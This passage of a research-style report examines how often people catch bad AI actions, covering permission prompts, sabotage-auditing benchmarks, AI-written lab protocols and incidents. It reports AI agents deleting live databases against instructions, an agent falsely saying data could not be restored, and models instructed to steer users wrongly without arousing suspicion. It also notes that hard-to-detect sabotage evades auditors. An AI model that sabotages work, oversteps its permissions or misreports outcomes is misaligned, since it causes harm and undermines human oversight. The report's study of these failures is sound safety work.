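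Anthropic was promoting the check, so it had an interest in a low figure for people. The vendor recorded the approvals, which leaves less room for error in the count, but the choice of commands, which Anthropic does not list, could still have favoured the check. The 89% also applies only to clear dangers. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested an earlier version of the check on deliberately ambiguous cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found that it missed far more than Anthropic had reported.

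The 13.6% catch rate may not hold in every workplace. But even if developers caught dangerous commands three times as often in their own projects, they would still approve most of them (59%).

### When people know they are judging requests

People stop many more dangers when judging requests is their main task. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game warns players about threats, which make up about 34% of the commands. Across more than 40,000 runs, the average player caught 66% of the threats.

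Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from agents that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, stopped 45% of the requests that broke a restriction.

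In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these overreaches.

| Experiment | What people were doing | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped | Sound requests stopped |
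|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding with an agent | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | Judging an agent's requests | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan | Supervising an assistant | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev | Looking for threats in a game | About 34% | 66% | Not reported |

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the frequency of bad requests could explain much of the gap, since people raise their threshold for flagging something when targets are rare. Under the bell-curve assumption used in the earlier code review example, raising that threshold by one standard deviation would have meant that Hossain's participants stopped only 13% of the bad requests, almost exactly the rate in Anthropic's trial, even though they were just as able to tell bad requests from good ones.

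High detection rates can also come from blocking too much. In the game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one harmless command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time.

How often people stopped a danger also varied with its kind. Players caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, but only about two thirds of those that sent data elsewhere, ran unknown code or read files the agent did not need. Yan's participants stopped 79% of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of them may have noticed that nobody had asked for the call but welcomed it, so the 12% figure may partly reflect what people want from an assistant.

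A request can also look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened before it. One group in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues saw the user's restriction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. They stopped 75% of the requests that were visibly wrong and 64% of those that were recognisable as wrong only from the history. The group had only 20 people, so the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that some people miss the connection between a request and what came before it, even when all the evidence is on the screen.

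### Assistants that mislead the people they help

Dangers can also reach people as advice or finished code, with no prompt to make a decision. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), professional developers did three programming tasks without being told that their AI assistant would suggest insecure code. Ten developers used an assistant that wrote whole passages of code on request. Between seven and nine of them, depending on the flaw, put the insecure code into their programs.

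The four security specialists among the ten developers with an assistant accepted 11 of their 16 planted flaws, while the other six developers accepted 22 of 24. Some of these failures show a lack of knowledge more than a lack of attention. Nine of the ten developers who worked without an assistant introduced the same one of the four flaws themselves. The other three flaws were much less common without an assistant, at rates between 11% and 44%, so the assistant's suggestions seem to have made the code worse.

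*Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (Anthropic, 2024) tested whether a model could steer people's decisions. Participants made fictional business decisions based on more information than they could absorb without an AI. The researchers told some versions of the model to push participants towards a wrong answer without arousing suspicion, and compared them with a version that had no such instruction. Participants chose correctly less often with the most aggressive version, but they also found it more suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect.

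Many participants noticed the sabotage, some by checking the model's work. Others accepted its advice without question, so Anthropic suggests that apathy or too much trust may have contributed more to wrong decisions than skilful manipulation did. The experiment was small and the models are long out of date, but it remains useful as an early attempt to measure suspicion as well as wrong decisions. Suspicion matters because people who detect sabotage may stop the model from trying again.

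A larger experiment found much less suspicion. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from agents that a simulated attacker had compromised. Afterwards they were asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of those who had seen a single disclaimer at the start answered "yes" or "unsure". The share was 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes for the three warnings, which makes the differences between them less certain.

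These percentages are not strictly detection rates, because someone who noticed something odd may still have used the agent's answer, or may have been suspicious of something harmless. Across the whole experiment, only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack.

### Sabotage that survives a long audit

In all these experiments, people spent seconds or minutes on each decision. Redwood Research's Auditing Sabotage Bench (2026) tests much longer checks. It uses nine codebases from machine-learning research and 11 altered versions of them, in which a small change reverses a main finding. Auditors see one codebase at a time with the paper that describes it, estimate the probability that someone sabotaged the code, and propose fixes.

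The benchmark scores the estimates by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that an auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The top-1 fix rate is the share of sabotaged codebases for which the auditor's first proposed fix would undo the sabotage.

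Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the AI auditors, with an AUROC of 0.77 and a correct first proposed fix for 42% of the sabotaged codebases, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026). The 31 human auditors, who had two hours and help from AI, did slightly worse, at 0.68 and 38%. One person created all the sabotage, and the codebases came from published papers that the AI systems may have seen in training, so the scores could overstate performance on unfamiliar work.

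Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, avoided the problem of familiar papers by using ten new research projects. A single human researcher carried out each project honestly and then again with sabotage, which produced 10 honest and 12 sabotaged records. The 25 auditors had 90 minutes per record, could use AI assistance and run experiments, and knew there was a 50% chance of sabotage.

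The human auditors' AUROC was 0.59, which is not reliably better than guessing. They fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have found one. Across all the human audits, 16 of the 33 flaws went completely undetected. The strongest AI auditors had AUROCs of about 0.73 and 0.74 and identified more of the flaws, but the study had too few projects to be sure that they outperform people.

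The detection rate depends on how much suspicion the auditor requires before rejecting a project, so the AUROC alone does not determine it. At one threshold, the auditors would have stopped 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. At a lower threshold, they would have stopped 82% and 73%. If 1% of all projects were sabotaged, 0.71% of those cleared at the first threshold would still be sabotaged.

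The 13.6% in Anthropic's trial is better compared with the 51% than with the 17%, because an auditor can rightly suspect a project without finding any of its flaws. The reasons for failure were also different. Most people can recognise an obviously destructive command if they are looking for one, as the players in the browser game showed. Shenoy's auditors were looking for sabotage and still couldn't tell it from the mistakes and questionable choices found in honest research. Extra time didn't clearly help them. Their AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes and 0.59 after 90, a difference that could be due to chance.

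A single detection rate for obvious and subtle dangers combined would depend mainly on the proportion of each. Suppose reviewers stop 88% of obvious dangers and 20% of subtle ones. Their overall rate is 74% if four fifths of the dangers are obvious, but 34% if four fifths are subtle, though the reviewers are equally good in both cases.

A saboteur can choose which attacks to use, so a capable one may be able to avoid those that people would catch. Before seeing any audits, Shenoy's saboteur rated how easy each attack would be to find, and the ratings matched the auditors' results moderately well across all 11 rated records. No auditor, human or AI, identified even part of the sabotage in the two attacks rated hardest. However, two attacks are very little evidence, and the saboteur knew the honest results beforehand, which a real one might not.

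## Laboratory trials: people following AI-written protocols

People who carry out an AI-written protocol by hand have more chances to notice a mistake than people who answer permission prompts. But the few published trials mostly measured whether the experiment worked, not whether anyone noticed errors in the instructions.

### Scientists carrying out GPT-5's changes

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment in which scientists followed instructions from the company's GPT-5 model. OpenAI ran it with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a cloning protocol, and the scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, which GPT-5 used to propose further changes. The only other human input was clarifying questions.

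Cloning here means joining pieces of DNA into a loop and putting the loop into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. The scientists used a gene for a fluorescent protein, a harmless and routine choice. Bacteria that take up a complete loop grow into visible colonies, so a protocol that produces more colonies from the same amount of DNA is more efficient.

GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining reaction in each of five rounds, 44 in total. The scientists counted the colonies from each version and compared the counts with a baseline, the standard reaction from a commercial kit. The best results went into the prompt for the next round. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria in a single round.

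The scientists measured each of these versions only once, so some of the apparent winners were probably lucky. If none of the 44 reactions made any difference, and chance typically doubled or halved each colony count, the best of the 44 would still look more than four times as good as the baseline, on average. Lucky results can also mislead the AI, because they shape what it proposes next. OpenAI found that one family of reactions varied a lot from run to run, and that a single unusually good result could get the whole family included in later rounds.

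The scientists then retested the top eight joining reactions with a wider range of DNA dilutions, and many of the gains shrank. The best reaction that held up came from the fifth round and was 2.6 times as efficient as the baseline in three independent experiments. The best of the 13 methods for getting DNA into bacteria gave a 36-fold gain, and combining it with that joining reaction gave a 79-fold gain. Sequencing confirmed that the colonies contained the right DNA.

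OpenAI was testing its own product, but the replication makes the 79-fold figure credible for this set-up. The figure may not apply to other cloning work, and OpenAI does not expect the new joining reaction to replace the standard one for most purposes.

### What served as oversight

OpenAI does not mention the scientists rejecting any reaction as unsound. The laboratory postponed some reactions because it lacked the ingredients. The scientists may have read every proposal critically, but the published results don't depend on whether they did.

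A strict review of the text might even have made the results worse. Most of the improvement came from concentrating the bacteria in a centrifuge before adding the DNA, a step scientists usually avoid because they consider these cells fragile. A careful expert would therefore have had good reason to remove it. The joining reaction was also hard to judge from experience, because it relied on two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had used together in a laboratory method.

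The checks OpenAI describes were all checks of outcomes. The scientists compared each version with the baseline, repeated the best ones and sequenced the DNA. They also ran the new joining reaction without one or both of the added proteins. It worked less well, which is evidence that the proteins caused the improvement and not, for example, the changes in temperature. These checks fit Paul Christiano's argument that people can often verify work they could not have produced.

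It was acceptable to check GPT-5's instructions only after the work was done because of decisions OpenAI and Red Queen Bio made before it proposed anything. They chose a harmless system, limited the task to one protocol and prohibited some ingredients, such as cell extracts. A bad instruction would have wasted a day or two and some materials. Counting colonies the next morning would not have protected anyone if a wrong step could have produced something dangerous.

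### Novices who could not judge the instructions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which most participants, unlike the scientists in the cloning experiment, did not know how to run a control and interpret the result. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

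The researchers modelled the tasks on producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only materials that do not cause disease. They told participants what to achieve but not how, so participants had to work out a protocol from chatbot answers, websites and videos, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%). The difference is one person, so the trial does not show that AI made people worse at the tasks. It doesn't rule out a substantial benefit either. AI users could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to finish as people without AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

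AI users did make more progress along the way, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That difference was just short of statistical significance.

AI users were behind the other group only in finishing the DNA assembly task, where the AI models gave particularly poor advice, often suggesting the wrong sequences and reagents. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right materials about as often as the other group.

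Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise an incorrect answer or to ask a useful follow-up question. The material requests fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a participant who asked for the wrong reagent might have followed bad AI advice, misunderstood good advice or guessed. The requests also don't show any bad advice that participants recognised and ignored.

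Outcome checks helped these participants less than they helped the scientists. People working on the DNA task could send samples for sequencing and get results within a day, and they could try again as often as they liked. They could tell from a wrong sequence that they had failed, but they still had to work out whether the cause was the DNA fragments, the reagents or their own technique. Someone who can't judge the instructions often can't diagnose the failure either, and may ask for help from the AI that gave the bad advice.

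Using AI at the bench seems to have made people trust it less. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. By contrast, the GitHub reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues approved more agent-written changes as they gained experience, possibly because a failed experiment is hard to overlook, while a bug may stay hidden long after someone approves the code. The lab participants may have trusted AI less without getting better at telling which instructions were wrong.

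Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. A video can show novices what healthy cells or good technique look like, which may help them notice when their own work looks different.

The trial is already dated because participants had access to GPT-5, the model in the cloning experiment, for only about the last two weeks. They also had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI users never uploaded a picture of their work.

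### A button that did not exist

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With so few people, chance could easily explain the difference. Specialists also stepped in when participants got stuck.

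While preparing for the trial, the researchers first had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound. It frequently told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, which the researchers called the "red-button" problem. Switching to o1 seemed to solve it, but participants then complained that the answers were too detailed and that sifting through them slowed their work.

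Even a complete novice can notice that a button mentioned in the instructions is missing. If the machine had had a red button that did something else, the novice would probably have pressed it. Working with real equipment therefore exposes instructions that are impossible to follow, but not wrong instructions that can be followed.

A person who notices the problem also may still not know what to do instead. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that a confident wrong instruction can waste hours and make unsafe improvisation more likely. A step a novice improvises has had even less review than the one it replaces.

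The Los Alamos researchers recommend that such studies keep participants under observation and choose a task in which no likely failure could create a hazardous material, rather than rely on participants to notice dangers. They consider a protocol unsuitable if its ingredients are harmless separately but dangerous together, even when no step calls for mixing them. Choosing materials this way protects participants even if they follow a bad instruction.

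### Finding faults in the text

A laboratory could also check a protocol before anyone starts work. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, tested how well AI models can do this on 2,649 short biological protocols, about half of which contained at least one faulty step. A fault could be an unsuitable action, the wrong material, a bad value such as an incorrect temperature, or a missing prerequisite, meaning something the step needs that no earlier step has prepared. The researchers also trained their own checker, BioPRM.

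| Checker | Faulty steps found | Sound steps flagged | Faulty protocols flagged | Sound protocols flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 56.6% | 8.4% | 75.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.6% | 10.6% | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 2.7% | 50.6% | 9.5% |
| BioPRM | 70.3% | 1.6% | 79.6% | 9.4% |

The general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic found little more than half of the faulty steps. They caught about three quarters of the faulty protocols, but also flagged close to half of the sound ones. A laboratory that used them would have to investigate many false alarms or start ignoring the warnings. Both companies have stronger models, which might do better.

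If 10% of a laboratory's AI-written protocols contained a fault and the laboratory used only those that GPT-6 Luna had passed, 4.6% of the protocols it used would still be faulty. With BioPRM as the checker, 2.4% would be. Overall accuracy is misleading here too, because a checker that called every step correct would have been right 88.5% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-6 Luna.

BioPRM was weakest on missing prerequisites, finding 49% of them. These are hard to catch by reading one line at a time, because the faulty step can look normal on its own. Someone at the bench might notice the gap when they need a solution that nobody has prepared, but by then the earlier steps may have used up the sample.

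These rates may not hold in practice. None of the protocols had more than seven steps, and the researchers created the faults with the help of language models. BioPRM had also been trained on faults of the same kind, which gave it an advantage over the others. People's accidental mistakes could be easier or harder to find, which is one reason *LabCompiler* (2026) includes real errors from student teams' protocols. Shao and colleagues did not test human checkers.

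The closest figures for people come from troubleshooting tests, in which they learn that an experiment has failed and must work out why. For TroubleshootingBench, described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists with PhDs wrote up 52 protocols they had used themselves. They then wrote three questions about each, adding a subtle or realistic mistake and describing the failure it caused. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that 12 other experts answered the questions and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, meaning that roughly four in five experts scored no higher than that. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%.

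The 36.4% does not measure how often experts would notice an error when reading a protocol. These experts already knew that something had gone wrong, which someone reading a new protocol would not. But they also had to identify the problem and how to fix it, while a reviewer can stop a protocol because one step looks odd. The protocols were also unpublished, so the experts could not rely on having seen them before.

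Experts did better when the protocols were well known and the errors were glaring. On ProtocolQA Open-Ended, another test that OpenAI reports, the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists was 54%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%. But on a difficult set of virology questions, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 57.8% for that newer model on the same test. An expert who reviews an AI-written protocol may therefore be worse at diagnosing problems than the AI that wrote it, especially if the procedure is unfamiliar.

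Keeping a person in charge of safety, as is usually advised, helps only if that person recognises the hazards the model missed. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions on laboratory safety and 404 scenarios that contained possible hazards. No model was flawless, and the paper recommends using even the best ones only under human oversight.

Newer models also struggle to adapt protocols to new experiments. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks based on changes scientists had made to published protocols in their own work. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the models may do better on routine changes. The researchers did not measure how human experts would score or test the models' answers in a laboratory.

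In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal writes that the models' answers can sound sensible but overlook how experiments behave. For example, a model may treat a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't. An experienced scientist holding the tube might notice the impurity, but a novice might not know that the colour or cloudiness was a sign of it.

### What physical work reveals and hides

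People following a protocol find some faults just by trying to carry it out. If it calls for a part the machine lacks or a reagent the laboratory doesn't stock, the work stops before any harm is done. Other faults show up a little later. In the Los Alamos pilot, the first two days generally ended with an overnight incubation, so participants who found nothing growing in the morning knew something had gone wrong. They lost a day but didn't spend the next two working on a failed sample.

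Some faults in a protocol produce a result that looks like success. Suppose an AI-written cloning protocol leaves out the antibiotic that kills bacteria without the new DNA. The next morning, colonies cover the plate, and a novice may think the experiment worked. A control plate would expose the mistake, because bacteria that never received any DNA would grow on it just as well. But if the AI also left out the control, the novice wouldn't notice the mistake until much later, perhaps after weeks of work with the wrong bacteria.

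Even with a good control, researchers can miss a problem that affects every result equally. OpenAI and its partners also built a robot that could follow a cloning protocol written in plain English. The robot and human scientists each ran the standard protocol and one of GPT-5's early improvements. GPT-5's version was 2.13 times as efficient as the standard one when the robot ran both, and 2.39 times when people did. The robot produced about ten times fewer colonies than the scientists with either protocol, so comparing only the ratios would make its performance look much closer to theirs than it was.

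Sequencing a colony's DNA shows whether it is the intended DNA, but not whether the reaction made an unwanted by-product. A saboteur who knew which measurements the laboratory planned could exploit such gaps.

Tests of protocol checking tend to omit silent faults, which leave an experiment looking successful. For *LABBench2* (2026), experts inserted errors that would cause "an unambiguous negative result". This makes the answers easier to grade, but running the experiment would probably have exposed these errors anyway. TroubleshootingBench has the same limitation because every question describes an experiment that has visibly failed. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a checker, human or AI, would catch a silent fault.

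### No measured detection rate at the bench

No published study appears to have measured how often people at the bench catch faulty steps in an AI-written protocol. The cloning experiment measured efficiency, and the Active Site and Los Alamos trials measured whether people completed their tasks. The results for newer models come from written tests, in which nobody carries out a protocol.

The Active Site trial's records may already contain some of the missing evidence. The researchers kept participants' chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks, so someone could look for wrong advice and check whether the participant followed it. But a researcher who helped run the trial wrote in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages is still an unsolved problem. The analysis would also cover only accidental mistakes by models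 from 2025.

A direct experiment would be easier to interpret. Researchers could plant one fault in a harmless protocol, such as a wrong incubation time, and record whether each participant objected before starting, noticed partway through, realised only when the protocol failed, or never found out. If a step could do irreversible harm, only the people who objected before reaching it would be a safeguard.

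## Incidents and the rules that require human sign-off

Incident reports describe the real damage done by a bad instruction, which experiments end too early to show. They trace the damage back to the person who let the instruction through or never had a chance to stop it. Organisations often respond to an incident by requiring someone to sign off on future changes.

### Bromide instead of table salt

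*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He told his doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors never saw the conversation, and they think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning.

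The man was the only person who could have stopped the instruction from being carried out. He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months. He could have learned from a pharmacist or a medical reference work that bromide is toxic, which doctors have known for a century. He had studied nutrition at college, so he may have felt qualified to judge the idea himself.

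The harm came to light when he went to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon began to hallucinate. A blood test appeared to show too much chloride, which he had been avoiding, because bromide registers as chloride in the laboratory's method. The doctors identified bromide as the cause with help from poison control specialists. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay.

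In *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, Live Science reports that it asked OpenAI about the case and that a spokesperson referred it to the company's terms, which tell users not to rely on ChatGPT's output alone.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing what they want, deleted the live database of an app owned by SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty, wiping the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

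No one approved those commands. SaaStr had told the agent to stop changing code and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no way of enforcing it. The agent's test work used the same database as the live app. SaaStr could have checked this beforehand, but the possibility had not occurred to anyone there.

The deletion was easy to notice, but the agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it anyway. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying but also mentions that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the agent may simply have been wrong. The Stack criticised Lemkin's "blithe acceptance" of the agent's claim. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company began to separate test databases from live ones.

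A person had more opportunity to intervene in a similar case in early 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases according to configuration files. Terraform normally lists the planned changes first, then makes them once someone confirms.

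Grigorev let Claude Code run both commands without a check between them, instead of "going through the plan manually", according to a passage quoted in the discussion that dsr12 (2026) started under the title *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop had left Terraform with the wrong information about which systems were real. As a result, an attempt to remove duplicates erased the live platform, including the database.

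He could have read the list of what Terraform was about to delete, and he had the expertise to understand it. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out that he covers Terraform in his courses. He learned that his database was gone when he asked the agent where it was.

Claude had also advised Grigorev not to put the new website on the same infrastructure as the course platform, according to Tom's Hardware, but he thought separate set-ups weren't worth the trouble and cost. His decision to overrule Claude made the accident more damaging.

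### Outdated advice at Amazon

Several outages hit Amazon's retail website within a week in March 2026. In one of them, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon hasn't published the advice or said which outage it caused. The engineer might have caught the mistake before part of the website failed by checking the age of the wiki page or asking the team that ran the system.

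AI's role in the other outages is disputed. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. That reference was deleted before the meeting, according to later Financial Times reporting summarised in Roytburg's (2026) *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

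Amazon also maintains that the cause of that one incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have. This is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own account, in which the user's error was following an AI tool's advice. More plausibly, the advice started the problem and weak limits on damage made it worse.

A similar dispute followed a failure in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed the company's Kiro coding agent to make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary. A tool that customers use to track their costs was down for 13 hours. Amazon blames "user error", specifically overly permissive access settings, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. A spokesperson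 added that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. The published accounts don't reveal whether anyone saw a prompt to authorise the deletion.

### The xz backdoor

In 2024 a human saboteur hid code in xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include. The saboteur, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. Jia Tan released two versions of xz that interfered with ssh, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

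Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* how the code was hidden. The saboteur disguised most of it as test data files, though no test used them. The line that activated it appeared only in the release archive that Linux distributions download, not in the public codebase. The code took effect only under certain conditions, such as when somebody was building a package for Debian or a related system, and it stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools.

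The saboteur had the authority to approve the release, and volunteers then accepted it into test versions of several Linux distributions. The volunteers could have compared the archive with the public codebase, but a difference would not have been suspicious in itself, because release archives usually contain some extra, automatically generated files.

Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins on a test system used too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A program that looks for memory errors had also reported problems, which the saboteur had tried to fix in the second version. Freund, who is "*not* a security researcher", traced the delay to xz. By then the new versions had reached few systems in regular use.

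The saboteur chose to hide the code in test files, which reviewers seldom read. Nobody had planned the check that exposed it. If the code had run half a second faster, it might have spread to many more servers before anyone looked.

### What incident reports can show

A well-documented incident proves that harm can happen in a particular way. Grigorev's case shows that an expert can skip a check that takes a minute, and the xz backdoor shows that a saboteur can get past several groups of reviewers. Anyone designing a safeguard can ask whether it would have prevented such an incident.

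Incident reports can't show how often people stop bad instructions, because successful checks rarely become news. A developer who declines a command that would have deleted a database has nothing to report. Ten published deletions could mean that people let through ten dangerous commands out of 12, or ten out of 10,000. The reports also leave out any sabotage that nobody has discovered.

Some incidents also provide little evidence about approval because no one had a chance to give it. In April 2026, another agent deleted the startup PocketOS's live data and backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the hosting company's system let a single request do this without confirmation.

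Public collections of incidents also introduce errors. The OECD's entry on Grigorev, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated that says he lost two and a half years of data. His own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, explains how the database was restored. Someone counting permanent losses from the summaries would wrongly include this one.

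Bank chief executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, reportedly told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused the wave of outages in November 2026. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) includes a similar explanation from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team, and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) also covers the claim. These early explanations are uncertain, and they don't establish that AI wrote the fixes. People may have written them in response to a warning from an AI tool and then applied them without enough testing.

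Other failures that week had different causes. Hanna and Muldowney report in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that authorities finally blamed newly installed fibre optic cable for the grounding of flights across the United States. Microsoft traced its email outage of almost 24 hours to a bug in a fix it had released in July, and ruled out AI agents. Woodruff (2026) describes Microsoft's report in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, and believes that developers are approving far more code than they can check, but concedes that none of the November outages has been traced to AI-written code.

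Incident surveys often measure the share of companies affected rather than the share of code changes that cause incidents. In a survey by the software company Undo, 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies reported an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). A company with one incident in 100,000 changes counts the same as a company with one in 100. The respondents also decided for themselves what "linked" meant, and Undo sells debugging tools.

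Incidents per change would be more informative. Woodruff cites a Faros AI analysis of about 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% in teams that used AI heavily. But those teams may also have changed the size of their pull requests, the kind of software they built or how they recorded incidents.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known law on human oversight of AI, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act separately requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

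Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when it gives recommendations for a human decision. But awareness is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. For systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, the article also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

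Most of the work described in this report falls outside Article 14. The high-risk category covers listed uses in fields such as hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure or in regulated products such as medical devices. It does not include ordinary coding agents or chatbots that draft cloning protocols. If a bank uses an agent to write software that scores loan applicants, Article 14 applies to the scoring system but normally not to the agent. The bank must have someone who can overrule a score, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to audit the code that produces it.

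Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law will not set a minimum share of bad outputs that overseers must catch, so a company could satisfy much of Article 14 with a clear display, a trained overseer and a stop button, without measuring how many bad outputs the overseer catches.

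### Sign-off and disclosure

In the briefing note quoted by the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, an Amazon senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false, but confirms that AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after the December failure. NDTV also reports a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon, with temporary practices meant to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business.

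Senior sign-off helps most when the problem is a lack of expertise or context. A senior engineer might know that a wiki page is out of date, or that two services share a database. Sign-off helps little with volume, because the same few people have to review everyone's work. If six engineers each submit five AI-assisted changes a day, a senior colleague who spends 20 minutes on each will need ten hours to review them. Butler and colleagues found a bias towards senior authors, so a senior sign-off can also make later reviewers less critical.

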